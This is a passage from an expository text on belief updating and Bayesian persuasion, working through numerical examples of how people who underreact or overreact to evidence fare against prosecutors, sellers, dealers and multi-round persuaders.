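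We can't tell from the average weights in Benjamin's survey which group ordinary people belong to. Verdicts are correct 54% of the time with the average weights for paid subjects, who neglected base rates heavily, and 83% of the time with the averages from experiments that showed signals one after another.

Underinference helps the judge only because the prosecutor adapts to it. Suppose instead that a neutral laboratory runs a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A positive result raises the correct probability of guilt to 63%, so a judge who follows Bayes' rule convicts on it and gets 80 out of 100 verdicts right. The judge with β = 0.5 reaches only 46%, acquits everyone and gets 70 right. The judge with β = 2 convicts on the same results as the Bayesian judge and also gets 80 right. With the laboratory's test, then, underinference makes the judge less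 accurate and overinference does her no harm, though overinference harms her a great deal when she faces the prosecutor.

### People who are nearly convinced

The strength formula of Augenblick and colleagues, with the estimates from their first card experiment, is more realistic than a fixed β. The next table applies it to judges with different priors. When judges update correctly, persuasion does not change the share of correct verdicts.

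| Prior belief in guilt | Correct updating | Strength formula | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 93% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 73% | 54% |
| 36% | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| 45% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| 48% | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Under the strength formula, a sceptical judge gains, because she discounts the strong evidence she needs and the prosecutor has to give her more of it. A judge with a prior of 45% exaggerates the weak evidence that is enough to persuade her, and ends up slightly less accurate than if she had heard nothing. In this model, persuasion harms only people who are already fairly close to acting, and the harm is small, peaking at a little under three percentage points at a prior of about 45%. It shrinks as the prior approaches 50%, because by then a prosecutor can get even a perfect reasoner to convict almost every defendant.

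A fixed β of 2, which exaggerates all evidence, has the opposite effect. It does the most harm to a sceptical judge who starts out thinking the probability of guilt is about 15%, because the prosecutor can persuade her with evidence that should have left her far from convicting. The card experiments suggest, however, that few people exaggerate all evidence.

### A buyer who distrusts the product

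De Clippel and Zhang examine the receiver's losses with an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A firm wants to sell a product to a customer who does not know how well it would suit her, and the firm decides how much she can find out, for instance by offering a trial version. The customer's belief is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and a fixed opinion about the product.

Suppose a mattress costs £600 and might be worth anything from nothing to £1,000 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. She expects it to be worth £500, so she won't buy it without more information. The firm does best with a trial that shows only whether the mattress is worth more than some cutoff. If she updates correctly, the firm sets the cutoff at £200, because values between £200 and £1,000 average £600, which is just enough to make her buy. She buys 80% of the time. In half of those purchases the mattress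 is worth less to her than she paid, and on average she gains nothing.

Suppose she gives a weight of 0.4 to the opinion that the firm's mattresses are worth only £300 to her. She will buy only if the trial justifies a value of at least £800, since 0.4 × £300 + 0.6 × £800 = £600, the price. The firm therefore has to raise the cutoff to £600. She then buys exactly when the mattress is worth more than its price and gains £80 on average, the most anyone could gain.

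More distrust than that reduces her gain. At a weight of 0.5 she needs evidence of a £900 value, so the firm sets the cutoff at £800, and her average gain falls to £60. Above a weight of 4/7, nothing can persuade her and she gains nothing. Unlike the judge's accuracy, her gain falls gradually, because the firm can keep raising the cutoff and does not have to choose between proof and failing to persuade.

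A bias in favour of the product hurts her from the start. If she gives a weight of 0.25 to the opinion that the mattress is worth £900, then after an uninformative trial she values it at 0.25 × £900 + 0.75 × £500 = £600, which is enough to make her buy. She loses £100 on average.

De Clippel and Zhang connect the example to a remark by the economist Joel Sobel that biases might survive evolution if they do their owners no harm. The distrustful buyer is weak support for that idea, because her bias helps her only when a seller controls the information. If an independent tester told her exactly what the mattress was worth to her, she would still wait for £800 and would gain £60 instead of £80.

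### When underreaction guarantees safety

The judge's accuracy was at least 70% at every level of linear underreaction. Pan and colleagues prove more generally that a receiver who underreacts linearly does at least as well with persuasion as without it, whatever the sender wants and however many states and actions there are.

The proof relies on her belief being a mixture of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. The expected advantage of one action over another changes linearly as her belief moves from the prior to the posterior. Her original choice is best at the prior, so if another action looks better at her mixed belief, it looks better still at the Bayesian posterior, which is the correct belief. So whenever she switches, the new action is better than her original choice. She may still stick with her original choice too often or switch to an action that isn't the best available, but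 neither mistake leaves her worse off than if nobody had approached her.

The same reasoning covers someone whose χ changes from one piece of evidence to the next, because it requires only that her belief lie between the prior and the Bayesian posterior. When there are two states, this is also true of a person who underinfers but weights her prior correctly, so the reasoning covers her too.

With three states, underinference no longer guarantees safety. Suppose a patient has condition A, B or C, each equally likely. An operation cures only B, and she should agree to it only if the chance of B is above 40%. Her doctor, who earns money from operations, runs a test with two possible readings. Patients with A always get the first reading, patients with C always get the second, and patients with B are equally likely to get either. After either reading, the correct probability of B is still one-third,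 so a patient who follows Bayes' rule refuses.

A patient with β = 0.5 takes the square roots of the likelihoods. After the first reading these are 1 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C, so she puts B at 41%. The second reading swaps the values for A and C, so she again puts B at 41%. She agrees to the operation whichever reading she gets, and on average it harms her. She correctly rules out one condition but underweights the evidence against B, so her belief in B ends up higher than both the prior and the correct posterior.

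The published version of de Clippel and Zhang's paper examines when persuasion is "detrimental to the receiver", and the patient's case suggests how far the danger extends. If some piece of evidence moves a person's belief off the line between her prior and the Bayesian posterior, one can construct an action that looks good to her but is bad under both the prior and the posterior. Someone who profits from that action can then use the evidence to harm her. A person whose belief varies smoothly with the correct one is safe in every situation only if she underreacts to every signal, in von Beringe and Whitmeyer's sense. Someone who overinfers or neglects base rates doesn't meet that condition, though many persuaders will never offer her a choice that harms her.

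### Whether it helps if the persuader knows

The results for the judge assume that the prosecutor knows how she updates. If he wrongly believes that she follows Bayes' rule, he will use the investigation that incriminates 30 innocent defendants. The judge with β = 2 convicts on those reports, as a Bayesian would, and gets 70 verdicts right. The judge with β = 0.5 reaches only a 40% belief in guilt from the same reports, so she acquits everyone and also gets 70 right. The prosecutor's mistake therefore removes the harm to the first judge and the benefit to the second.

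Pan and colleagues show that a receiver who underreacts linearly can be better or worse off when the sender knows her bias. Their abstract example fits an adviser selling a client a stake in a start-up that has a 10% chance of success. A small stake gains the client 4 if the start-up succeeds and loses her 1 if it fails. A large stake gains her 54 or loses her 51. She should stay out if the chance of success is below 20%, take the small stake between 20% and 50%, and take the large one above 50%. The adviser earns 2 from a small stake and 10 from a large one.

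If her adviser thinks she updates correctly, he aims for the large stake, with evidence that has one chance in five of justifying a belief of 50%. If her χ is 0.8, that evidence raises her belief only to 18%, so she stays out and gains nothing. An adviser who knew her χ would know that she would never buy the large stake, since even proof would raise her belief only to 28%. He would aim for the small stake instead, which would require evidence that justifies a belief of 60%. She would get such evidence one time in six and gain 2 each time, or a third on average.

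If χ is two-thirds, she does better with the adviser who misjudges her. His evidence raises her belief to 23%, which is enough for her to take the small stake, although the correct probability is 50%. She gains 0.30 on average. The adviser who knows her only needs evidence that makes the correct probability 40%, so he gives her weaker evidence more often, and she gains 0.25 on average. By Pan and colleagues' theorem, neither adviser can leave her worse off on average than staying out, which gives her zero.

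### A simplistic view of the world

A person can weigh every signal correctly and still reach the wrong belief because she starts from a wrong prior. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a receiver who knows how common each of two features is but treats them as unrelated. In their example, a company that cares only about profit must decide whether to continue a factory project, while the sustainability consultant it hires cares only about whether the project is sustainable.

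| | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 50% | 15% |
| Sustainable | 20% | 15% |

Without advice, the company ends the project, which is the right decision for profit 70% of the time. The consultant wants it to continue every sustainable project, but many of those lose money. To make her recommendation credible, she also has to recommend some profitable but unsustainable projects. If the company knows the table, she recommends a third of these. Her recommendation then gives the company no reason to prefer continuing or ending the project, and its decision is still right 70% of the time.

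A company with a simplistic view multiplies the 35% of projects that are sustainable by the 30% that are profitable and concludes that 10.5% are both. The true figure is 15%. The company therefore trusts the consultant's recommendation less, and she has to recommend 72% of the profitable but unsustainable projects to persuade it. The company is now right 75.8% of the time, and the consultant gets the decision she wants 89% of the time instead of 95%.

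Senkov and Kerman prove that the simplistic view helps the receiver if and only if it makes the states in which the two sides agree seem less likely than they are. Here both sides want to continue sustainable, profitable projects and end unsustainable, loss-making ones. These two types make up 65% of projects, but the company thinks they make up 56%. It therefore underestimates how far its interests match the consultant's, and its excessive suspicion forces her to be more informative.

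The same mistake hurts the company if profit and sustainability tend not to go together. Suppose only 5% of projects have both, 30% are sustainable but loss-making, 25% are profitable but unsustainable, and 40% have neither. The company still thinks the two sides agree about 56% of projects, but the true figure is 45%. The consultant does best to recommend every project that is both sustainable and profitable, along with 43% of the sustainable, loss-making ones. The company believes half of the projects she recommends are profitable, when only 28% are. It makes the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 70% without her.

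### When less information is better

Someone who updates correctly never has a reason to turn down free information. The statistician David Blackwell formalised this in the 1950s. One experiment is more informative than another if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added, and a person who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well with the more informative experiment in every decision. This guarantee doesn't hold for the judge with β = 2, who gets 54 verdicts right if she reads the prosecutor's reports and 70 if she ignores them.

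More information can still make someone who underreacts to evidence worse off, although she never does worse than with no information. The judge with β = 0.5 convicts when the correct probability of guilt reaches 70%. The prosecutor's best investigation produces incriminating reports that raise the probability to exactly 70%, and with this investigation the judge is right 87% of the time overall. Suppose a helpful clerk adds a further test in the cases with incriminating reports, which lowers the correct probability to 65% in half of those cases and raises it to 75% in the other half. The judge should still convict in all of them, but at 65% she acquits. Her accuracy falls to 81%, although she has strictly better information than before.

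This happens because she changes her verdict at the wrong point. More detail can push a case she was deciding correctly back across that point, which harms her more than the detail helps. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer report a related result, proved by Whitmeyer in 2023, that in problems with two states the only kind of updating besides Bayes' rule under which people always prefer more information is one that avoids extreme beliefs. For example, a judge might update correctly up to 90% and go no further. She changes her verdict at the right point whenever it lies below 90%. If conviction requires more certainty than that, she never convicts, so further evidence cannot lead her into a new mistake.

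## Can someone who overreacts be exploited through the choices they are offered?

The prosecutor and the boiler firm chose the evidence. A bookmaker, broker or insurer often cannot control the news but decides what to offer people after they hear it. The Dutch book argument, which uses betting to defend Bayes' rule, relies on a bookmaker like this.

### What the bookmaker needs

Suppose an investor thinks a company has an even chance of winning a government contract. An analyst is about to publish a report that will be right 55% of the time, so a favorable report should raise the investor's estimate to 55% and an unfavorable one should lower it to 45%. The investor knows this, but when the report arrives she moves her estimate to 60% or 40%.

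The bookmaker who profited from the homeowner can also profit from the investor, this time without a side bet. Before the report comes out, he buys two tickets from her for 55p each. One pays £1 if the company wins, and its sale is void unless the report is good. The other pays £1 if the company loses, and its sale is void unless the report is bad. Once the report is out, he sells her back the ticket whose sale stands for 60p, so she ends up 5p poorer either way. Most versions of this Dutch book need more steps. A worked example in Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* uses three wagers, one of them made later than the others, and the victim loses two cents whatever happens.

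The bookmaker can beat an investor who underreacts just as easily. If a good report raises her estimate only to 52%, he sells her the ticket for 55p before the report and buys it back for 52p afterwards. The argument therefore counts against every departure from Bayes' rule and gives no reason to prefer one error to another.

The argument needs an investor who accepts any bet that looks fair, as well as a bookmaker who can read the report and trade before and after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* objects that a person can simply refuse to bet, and that inconsistent beliefs would be profitable for someone surrounded by generous bookmakers. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) points out that the theorems behind the argument hold only under certain assumptions about what evidence a person might receive, and concludes that the argument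 for updating by Bayes' rule is invalid.

The bookmaker also cannot be sure of a profit from an investor who wrongly believed from the start that the analyst was right 60% of the time, because that investor would have originally charged 60p for the tickets.

### A dealer who hasn't seen the report

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer take away most of the bookmaker's powers. In their model, an investor and a hostile dealer start with the same prior, and she sees a report in private. The dealer knows how accurate the report is and how she interprets it, but not which report she got. He then offers her a menu of bets, from which she can pick one or none. He wants to minimize her average payoff across all possible reports, calculated with the correct probabilities. They say he can exploit her if he can make that average as far below zero as he likes.

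Suppose the dealer offers a ticket that costs 58p and pays £1 if the company wins. After a good report the investor values the ticket at 60p and buys it, expecting to gain 2p. It is really worth 55p, so she loses 3p on average each time she buys. After a bad report she values it at 40p and turns it down. The dealer doesn't need to know which report she saw, because she decides whether to buy. He can also offer a matching ticket that pays if the company loses. She will then buy one or the other after every report, and her average loss per report doubles from 1.5p to 3p.

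Raising the stakes doesn't change which bets she likes. If the dealer sells the first ticket in bundles of 66,667, she still expects to gain, but her average loss is £1,000. He can make that loss as large as he likes by selling bigger bundles.

The trick works because 58p is more than the ticket is worth after either report, so someone who updated correctly would never buy it. Whenever a report moves the investor's belief outside the range of correct posteriors, here 45% to 55%, the dealer can find a bet that looks good to the investor but is bad at every correct belief. The £400 boiler was the same kind of offer. It was worth taking only if the chance of a crack was above 40%, and the correct chance never exceeded 31%.

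With more than two possible reports, an overreactor may be safe. Suppose the reports justify beliefs of 30%, 55% and 70%, and the investor misreads only the middle one, as 60%. If she buys a ticket priced just under 60p, she loses nearly 5p on average after the middle report but gains slightly more than 10p on average after the strongest one. If the strongest report comes up at least half as often as the middle one, no menu can make her lose on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer exclude such cases by assumption, and with two states their assumption allows only two reports.

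The unlimited loss is also more a feature of the model than a forecast. A bundle of 66,667 tickets costs £38,667, and most people couldn't or wouldn't stake that much for an edge of 2p a ticket. Rival dealers would undercut the 58p price until it came close to 55p. People in the card experiments also made a smaller mistake, turning a 55% signal into a belief of about 56.5%, not 60%. At 56p a ticket, the dealer would have to sell such a person tickets costing £112,000 to make them lose £1,000 on average.

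### Why the same dealer can't hurt an underreactor

Now suppose the report is right 80% of the time, but the investor moves only to 70% after a good report and 30% after a bad one. The dealer's best chance of hurting her is after a bad report, when she thinks the company has a 30% chance and the correct figure is 20%. He offers her a £1 ticket on the company for 25p. She buys it after a bad report and loses 5p on average. But she also buys it after a good report, when the ticket is worth 80p, and gains 55p on average. The two reports are equally likely, so her average gain across both is 25p.

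He can't avoid this by changing the price. A price can hurt her after a bad report only if it is between 20p and 30p. Every such price is below the 50p the ticket is worth on average before the report, and she buys whichever report she gets.

He could try to lure her away from the bargain with a second offer that she prefers after good news. The table shows one attempt, a ticket that costs 34p and pays £1.14.

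| Offer | Her estimate after a bad report | Correct value after a bad report | Her estimate after a good report | Correct value after a good report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 25p, pays £1 | +5p | −5p | +45p | +55p |
| Costs 34p, pays £1.14 | +0.2p | −11.2p | +45.8p | +57.2p |

She takes the first ticket after a bad report and the second after a good one, as the dealer hoped, but her average gain rises from 25p to 26.1p. If she likes a lure less than the first ticket at 30% and more at 70%, its value must rise faster than the first ticket's as the chance of a win rises, so at the correct 80% it is even further ahead. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer add one offer at a time to prove that no menu of any length, with any number of states, can make her lose on average. The result requires her belief after every report to lie between her prior and the Bayesian posterior, the same condition that protected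 her from a persuader.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with identifying all the updating rules under which some information is never worse than none. He describes the exploitation result as simpler and closely related.

### Mistakes that look cautious

When only two reports are possible, underreacting to both is the only error that can't be exploited. Someone whose belief stays within the range of correct beliefs can still be exploited if it moves in the wrong direction from her prior. The homeowner who underweighted both her prior and the boiler test raised her estimate of a crack from 10% to 11.2% after a reassuring result. After either result, she would pay 11p for a ticket that pays £1 if her boiler is cracked, although the ticket is worth 10p on average.

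Confirmatory bias can leave people open to exploitation, even though it might seem harmless because it preserves what they already believe. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer test a model of it by the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, in which a person reads confirming evidence correctly but sometimes mistakes contrary evidence for confirming evidence. Suppose 100 investors start out two-thirds sure that the company will win, and each sees a report that is right 80% of the time. A good report should take them to 89% and a bad one to 33%. Sixty get a good report and forty a bad one, and ten of the forty misread it as good. A dealer offers a ticket for 88p that pays £1 if the company wins. The sixty gain about 0.9p each on average, the ten lose nearly 55p each, and the other thirty decline. The group loses about £4.90, or roughly 5p per investor. However rare the misreading is, the dealer can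 profit by setting the price close enough to 89p. Every investor ends up with a belief that would be correct after one of the two reports, but the ten who misread theirs have the belief that fits the other report.

Random errors are safe if every belief the investor might end up with lies between the prior and the correct posterior. An investor who sometimes says 60% after an 80% signal and sometimes 75% is safe. If she instead says 65% on most days and 85% now and then, her average is still below 80%, but a dealer can offer her tickets at 83p that she will buy only on the days she says 85%. He doesn't need to know which days those are. Averages like the ones in most updating experiments therefore can't show that people who underreact on average are safe, because the same average can include occasional overshooting.

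Even a person who updates perfectly can be exploited if her prior is wrong. If the correct prior is 50% and she starts from 60%, a good report that is 80% accurate takes her to 86% instead of 80%, and she overpays for the ticket. A bad report takes her to 27% instead of 20%, which looks like underreaction to someone with the correct prior. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two states and two reports, a wrong prior always makes a person overreact to one of the reports. If she starts from 90%, she also stays above 50% after the bad report, when she should be at 20%. The calculation assumes that the dealer's prior is correct, and he loses if hers is better.

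Some people might distort the correct probability in the same way whatever their prior. For example, someone might always believe 70% when the evidence justifies 80%. If her prior is 50%, she underreacts and is safe. If her prior is 90%, she overreacts to the bad news and will pay 25p for a ticket worth 20p that pays out if the company loses. She is safe at a prior of 50% only if her belief is between 50% and 80%, and at a prior of 90% only if it is between 80% and 90%. Only 80% meets both conditions, and the same argument applies to every other probability. So among rules whose distortion doesn't depend on the prior, Bayes' rule is the only one that is safe at every prior. This doesn't rule out linear underreaction, because its distortion changes with the prior.

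This means that an aversion to extreme beliefs, which Von Beringe and Whitmeyer describe as relatively innocuous, is innocuous only for people with moderate priors. Suppose a woman never lets her belief go above 90%. If it ought to be 97%, and mildly bad news should lower it to 95%, she stays at 90% and will pay 7p for a ticket against the company that is worth 5p. She still prefers to have the news, as an earlier section reported of people with this aversion, because without it she would also have been at 90% and would have paid 7p for a ticket worth only 3p.

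### Is underreaction common because it is safer?

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that one reason underinference dominates in the experiments Benjamin reviewed is that it is safer, as their theorems imply. Whether it is safer depends on who makes the offers. Suppose the evidence justifies 70% confidence in a claim, and a disinterested stranger offers tickets that pay £1 if the claim is true, at prices equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and £1. Someone who is 80% confident buys by mistake when the price is between 70p and 80p, and loses 5p on average when she does. Someone who is 60% confident declines by mistake when the price is between 60p and 70p, and misses an average gain of 5p. Either error costs an average of half a penny per offer.

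The difference appears when somebody chooses the price. A hostile dealer will charge the first person 79p and take 9p from her each time, but he cannot make the second lose money. If a seller in a hurry asks 61p, though, the second person turns down a gain of 9p. Missed gains grow with the stakes just as losses do, so comparing "unlimited loss" with "no loss" leaves out the gains people miss.

Whitmeyer gives an example in which a project gains 20 if conditions are good and loses 30 if they are bad, and the prior probability of good conditions is 50%. Three equally likely signals should move that probability to 0%, 62.5% and 87.5%. Someone who updates correctly goes ahead after the second and third signals and earns 5 on average. Someone whose belief is halfway between the prior and the Bayesian posterior reaches only 56% after the second signal, below the 60% needed to go ahead. She goes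 ahead only after the third signal and earns 4.58 on average.

So caution helps a person who meets more people setting prices against her than bargains that nobody designed. That may well describe a shopper or a small investor, but it doesn't show that people became cautious because caution helps them, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Benjamin's paid subjects underinferred but neglected their priors even more. With their average weights, the homeowner would estimate 56% after a positive test instead of 31%, and a dealer could sell her a ticket worth 31p for 55p. Overreaction is also common among investors, who ought to gain the most from caution because they trade against people trying to profit from them.

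Underreaction can also be explained without an adversary. In Noor and Yang's model, a person who suspects that her source may be uninformative reacts less to rarer signals in every experiment. They prove that no alternative account of the source would make a person react *more* to rarer signals in every experiment. Doubt about sources would therefore lead to underreaction far more readily than to overreaction. The complexity account of Ba and colleagues can also explain why people who underreact with two bags overreact with three, which the safety argument does not. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer themselves find the complexity account a compelling explanation for the overreaction of forecasters and investors.

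### Learning over the long run

A dealer's profit would matter less if experience corrected people's mistakes. In *Non-Bayesian Learning*, Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010) studied a person who sees a long series of independent observations and, after each one, changes her belief by some multiple of the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. A multiple below 1 is linear underreaction, and a multiple above 1 is overreaction. They assume she starts out giving the truth a probability above zero.

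If she underreacts, her forecasts eventually become accurate, as a Bayesian's do. If she overreacts strongly, she may become certain of something false. In their example the coin is fair, but she also considers one biased towards tails. If the biased coin lands heads 40% of the time and she changes her belief three times as much as she should, then once she thinks the fair coin very unlikely, each head multiplies her belief in it by 1.75 and each tail halves it. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.875, so over many tosses it tends to sink towards zero. A Bayesian's multipliers are 1.25 and 0.83, whose product is 1.04, so her belief in the fair coin tends to recover. The overreactor who gets stuck will permanently put the chance of tails at 60%, and on every toss a dealer can sell her, for 55p, a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands tails.

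Strong overreactors can get stuck, but they also reach the truth with positive probability. The original proof put the chance of ending up wrong in the example at one-half or more. After the economist Kim-Sau Chung found an error, a corrigendum withdrew that figure and showed only that the chance is above zero. In this example, she can get stuck only if she moves her belief more than twice as far as she should. The card players exaggerated signals about as strong as those in the example by a factor of about 1.3. Epstein and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that mild overreaction never leads people permanently astray.

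Whether the theorem's trap applies also depends on the form of the error. Under Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = 2, a person doubles the log likelihood ratio of every toss, so her running total is exactly twice a Bayesian's, apart from the prior. The two totals eventually have the same sign, so she learns the truth however large β is. The trap applies to people who overshoot in probability rather than in log odds, and experiments on single signals do little to show which of these errors people make over thousands of observations.

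Underreaction can also fail to protect a person if its size depends on the news. Suppose the same person updates correctly after every tail but moves only half as far as she should after a head. When she thinks the fair coin unlikely, a head and a tail together reduce her belief in it to 0.94 of its previous level. Over many flips she may become certain that the coin is biased, although she never overreacts. A person who habitually discounts one kind of news, such as bad news about herself, is in the same position. The dealer's theorem still protects her on any single report, because each new belief lies between her prior and the correct posterior. But that protection depends on her current prior being correct, and her prior becomes wrong over time.

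All of this assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the person considers. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, drop that assumption and find that underreaction then does better than Bayes' rule. Suppose the coin is fair, but people consider only two possibilities, that it lands heads 30% or 60% of the time. A Bayesian becomes certain of 60%, the closer of the two. A person who underreacts more and more as the tosses accumulate, but never stops learning entirely, ends up giving the 60% coin a probability of two-thirds and the 30% coin one-third. She therefore gives heads a 50% chance, which is right, while the Bayesian's forecasts get worse as she grows more confident in 60%. The result requires underreaction to grow with the evidence, which resembles Benjamin's finding that people underinfer more from larger samples. But although the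 person who underreacts predicts the tosses correctly, she still doesn't know that the coin is fair.

Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, applies a similar idea to financial markets. A Bayesian and an underreacting trader, equally patient and with the same information, trade indefinitely. Whatever happens, the underreactor never loses all her wealth to the Bayesian, although the share of the economy's consumption she is guaranteed could be small. If some combination of the models they both consider is more accurate than any single one, and she underreacts strongly enough, the Bayesian eventually loses all his wealth to her. In one way, this supports the safety explanation better than the hostile dealer does, because nobody in the market designs offers to hurt anyone. The underreactor also avoids the Dutch book, because she anticipates how she will update and prices her early trades accordingly.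 But the model doesn't include an overreacting trader for comparison.

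## Does it matter whether evidence comes all at once or in pieces?

The coin tosses in the last section showed that a small mistake can grow over a long series of observations, but nobody chose those observations. A persuader can put his evidence into one report or spread it over several, and he can look at each result before deciding whether to go on. Suppose the prosecutor may order as many investigations as he likes, one after another, but must report every result. The judge knows how each investigation works, updates after each one, and gives her verdict at the end.

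### Why timing is irrelevant to a correct updater

If the homeowner follows Bayes' rule, two positive boiler tests bring her belief to 64% whether she sees the readings together or one after the other. Log likelihood ratios add up, and the order in which they are added doesn't change the sum.

The prosecutor also gains nothing by choosing later tests based on earlier results. Any plan leaves a judge who updates correctly with one of several beliefs that average to her prior, and he could produce the same beliefs, with the same probabilities, in a single investigation. If she starts at 30%, she therefore convicts at most 60 defendants in 100, however many rounds he uses.

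Other judges may end up with different beliefs after the same evidence, depending on its order and whether it comes all at once or in pieces. In an example from Azrieli and Das, a person with linear underreaction (χ = 0.5) starts at 50% and sees two reports, each right 75% of the time, that point in opposite directions. The correct belief is 50%, but she ends at 49.1% if the favourable report comes first and 50.9% if it comes second. If both reports are favourable, the correct belief is 90%, but she reaches 73% when she sees them one at a time and 70% when she sees them together. A distortion function can predict her belief from the correct posterior after one round of evidence but not after two, because the same correct posterior can then lead to different beliefs.

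### A judge who never rules anything out

Azrieli and Das consider a judge who starts 25% sure of guilt, convicts at 50% and has χ = 0.5. To get a conviction in a single round, the prosecutor needs a report that justifies a belief of 75%. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts about 33, of whom 25 are guilty and 8 are innocent. The report proves the other 67 innocent, but the judge's belief in their guilt falls only to 12.5%.

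The prosecutor can therefore keep testing people he knows to be innocent. Suppose his next test always incriminates the guilty and incriminates one innocent person in 49. If the judge starts this round with a 12.5% belief that the defendant is guilty, an incriminating result should raise it to 87.5%. She moves only halfway, to 50%, and convicts. This adds only one or two convictions. The prosecutor does better if he drops the decisive first report, gives her a long run of very weak reports, and stops as soon as she reaches 50%. Under the formula for linear underreaction, she then convicts all the guilty defendants and about a fifth of the innocent ones, or 40% of all defendants.

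Azrieli and Das prove that extra rounds of evidence help the sender in every problem where the receiver has two actions and the sender always prefers the one she wouldn't take without new evidence. They assume that the receiver never rules out any state, and that repeated evidence for a belief eventually brings her to it. They also assume that her prior lies within the range of beliefs that each investigation might give her, as it does under linear underreaction. If an investigation could push all her possible beliefs in the same direction, there would be problems in which one round always persuaded her, so extra rounds couldn't help.

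The judge's stubbornness still limits what the prosecutor can do. Among innocent defendants, her average belief in guilt can't rise above the 25% she started with, so at most half of them can ever reach 50%. Azrieli and Das conclude that she convicts at most 62.5% of all defendants. Using odds instead of probabilities gives a lower limit. Among innocent defendants, a correct updater's odds of guilt never average more than the starting odds of one-third, and mixing in the prior can only lower that average. Conviction requires odds of 1, so the judge can convict at most a third of the innocent, or 25 of every 75. Adding the 25 guilty defendants gives at most 50 convictions per 100 defendants, the same rate as for a correct updater.

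| Evidence | Convictions per 100 | Innocent convicted, out of 75 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| One round | 33 | 8 | 92 |
| Long run of weak reports | 40 | 15 | 85 |
| Upper limit for any number of rounds | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Azrieli and Das measure the sender's gain and do not calculate the judge's accuracy, but in their example her accuracy falls as the prosecutor adds rounds. The judge already convicts everyone who is guilty after one round, so every extra conviction is a mistake. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible still can't push her accuracy below the 75% she would get by acquitting everyone.

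That protection depends on what the persuader wants. Pan and colleagues' guarantee that a linear underreactor never loses from persuasion covers only a single round, and applying the same formula repeatedly shows that she can lose over several. Suppose an investor with χ = 0.5 thinks a company has a 30% chance of being sound and will invest if her belief reaches two-thirds. A fraudster earns money only if she invests in an unsound company. He starts with a complete audit. If the company is sound, her belief rises to 65%, she doesn't invest, and he stops. If it is unsound, her belief falls to 15%, and he orders two more tests that sound companies always pass. Unsound companies pass the first one time in 20 and the second one time in eight. Passing both raises her belief to 46% and then to 67%, so she invests. She therefore invests in one unsound company in 160 and never in a sound one. The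 harm is small, and it occurs only because she still gives her old belief half the weight after a complete audit has found the company unsound.

### Repeating good news

A sender may want his audience to be as confident as possible, rather than to make a particular decision. Suppose a fund manager's pay is proportional to his client's belief that the fund is good. Her belief starts at 50%, and she has χ = 0.5. In a single round her beliefs must average 50%, so he can't raise his expected pay.

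With more rounds, he can tell her the truth and then choose whether to repeat it. If the fund is bad, her belief drops to 25% and he stops. If it is good, her belief rises to 75%, and he keeps showing her the proof, which takes it to 87.5% and then closer to certainty. Her average belief approaches 62.5%. He can raise that average to 63.5% by starting with a vaguer report that is always favourable when the fund is good and favourable 41.5% of the time when it is bad. A favourable report raises her belief to 60%, so if he then reveals that the fund is bad, it falls only to 30%, not 25%. Azrieli and Das show that no plan can raise her average belief above 75%, because her average belief when the fund is bad can't rise above 50%. They do not solve for the best plan.

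Whether the fund is good or bad, the client's beliefs end up closer to the truth than if she had heard nothing. But her remaining error is always in the manager's favor, because he corrects her underreaction only when doing so benefits him.

An honest adviser can use repetition too. If a patient with χ = 0.8 is 50% sure she needs treatment and will accept it once she is two-thirds sure, proof that she needs it raises her belief only to 60%. Seeing the proof again raises it to 68%, and she agrees. Azrieli and Das prove that a sender who shares the receiver's goals gains from extra rounds whenever one round can't guarantee the best decision in every state.

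These results assume that each new belief becomes the starting point for the next update. If the person keeps correct track of the evidence and applies her bias once at the end, timing makes no difference. If she is pulled back towards her original opinion after every report, the fund manager's repeated proof leaves her at 75% however often she sees it. Azrieli and Das cite a 2025 experiment by Sarnoff in which many subjects' updates depended on more than their previous belief and the new evidence. Experimenters have not yet established which version describes people best.

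### Which errors make timing matter

Some people misweigh every signal, yet a persuader has no reason to care about the timing of the signals they receive. A judge with α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubles every log likelihood ratio. Doubling two numbers and then adding them gives the same answer as adding them and then doubling the total, so her rule is divisible, meaning that she reaches the same final belief whether she processes signals together or one after another. The same is true for any other fixed β when α = 1.

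Kobayashi proves that divisible rules are exactly those for which a sender's best payoff is the same with one round as with two in every persuasion problem. The theorem has four conditions:

- The person's rule has a distortion function, so that one round of evidence affects her only through the correct posterior.
- Her belief changes continuously with her prior and the evidence, different correct posteriors lead her to different beliefs, and she never rules out a state that the correct posterior leaves open.
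- After proof, her belief doesn't depend on where she started.
- She acts only after the last round.

The third condition excludes linear underreaction, because a person who mixes her prior into her updated belief always remains partly influenced by it. Kobayashi's second theorem replaces this condition with the requirement that an uninformative report leave beliefs unchanged, and it covers only senders who care solely about the receiver's action. For these senders, timing doesn't matter if updating satisfies a slightly weaker form of divisibility. Linear underreaction doesn't satisfy that form either, so some sender of this kind strictly prefers two rounds of evidence to one.

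Martin Cripps showed in 2018 that, under one further technical condition, all divisible rules work the same way. The person converts her belief to another scale, applies Bayes' rule there, and converts the answer back. With β = 2, for instance, she takes the square root of her odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio, and squares the result.

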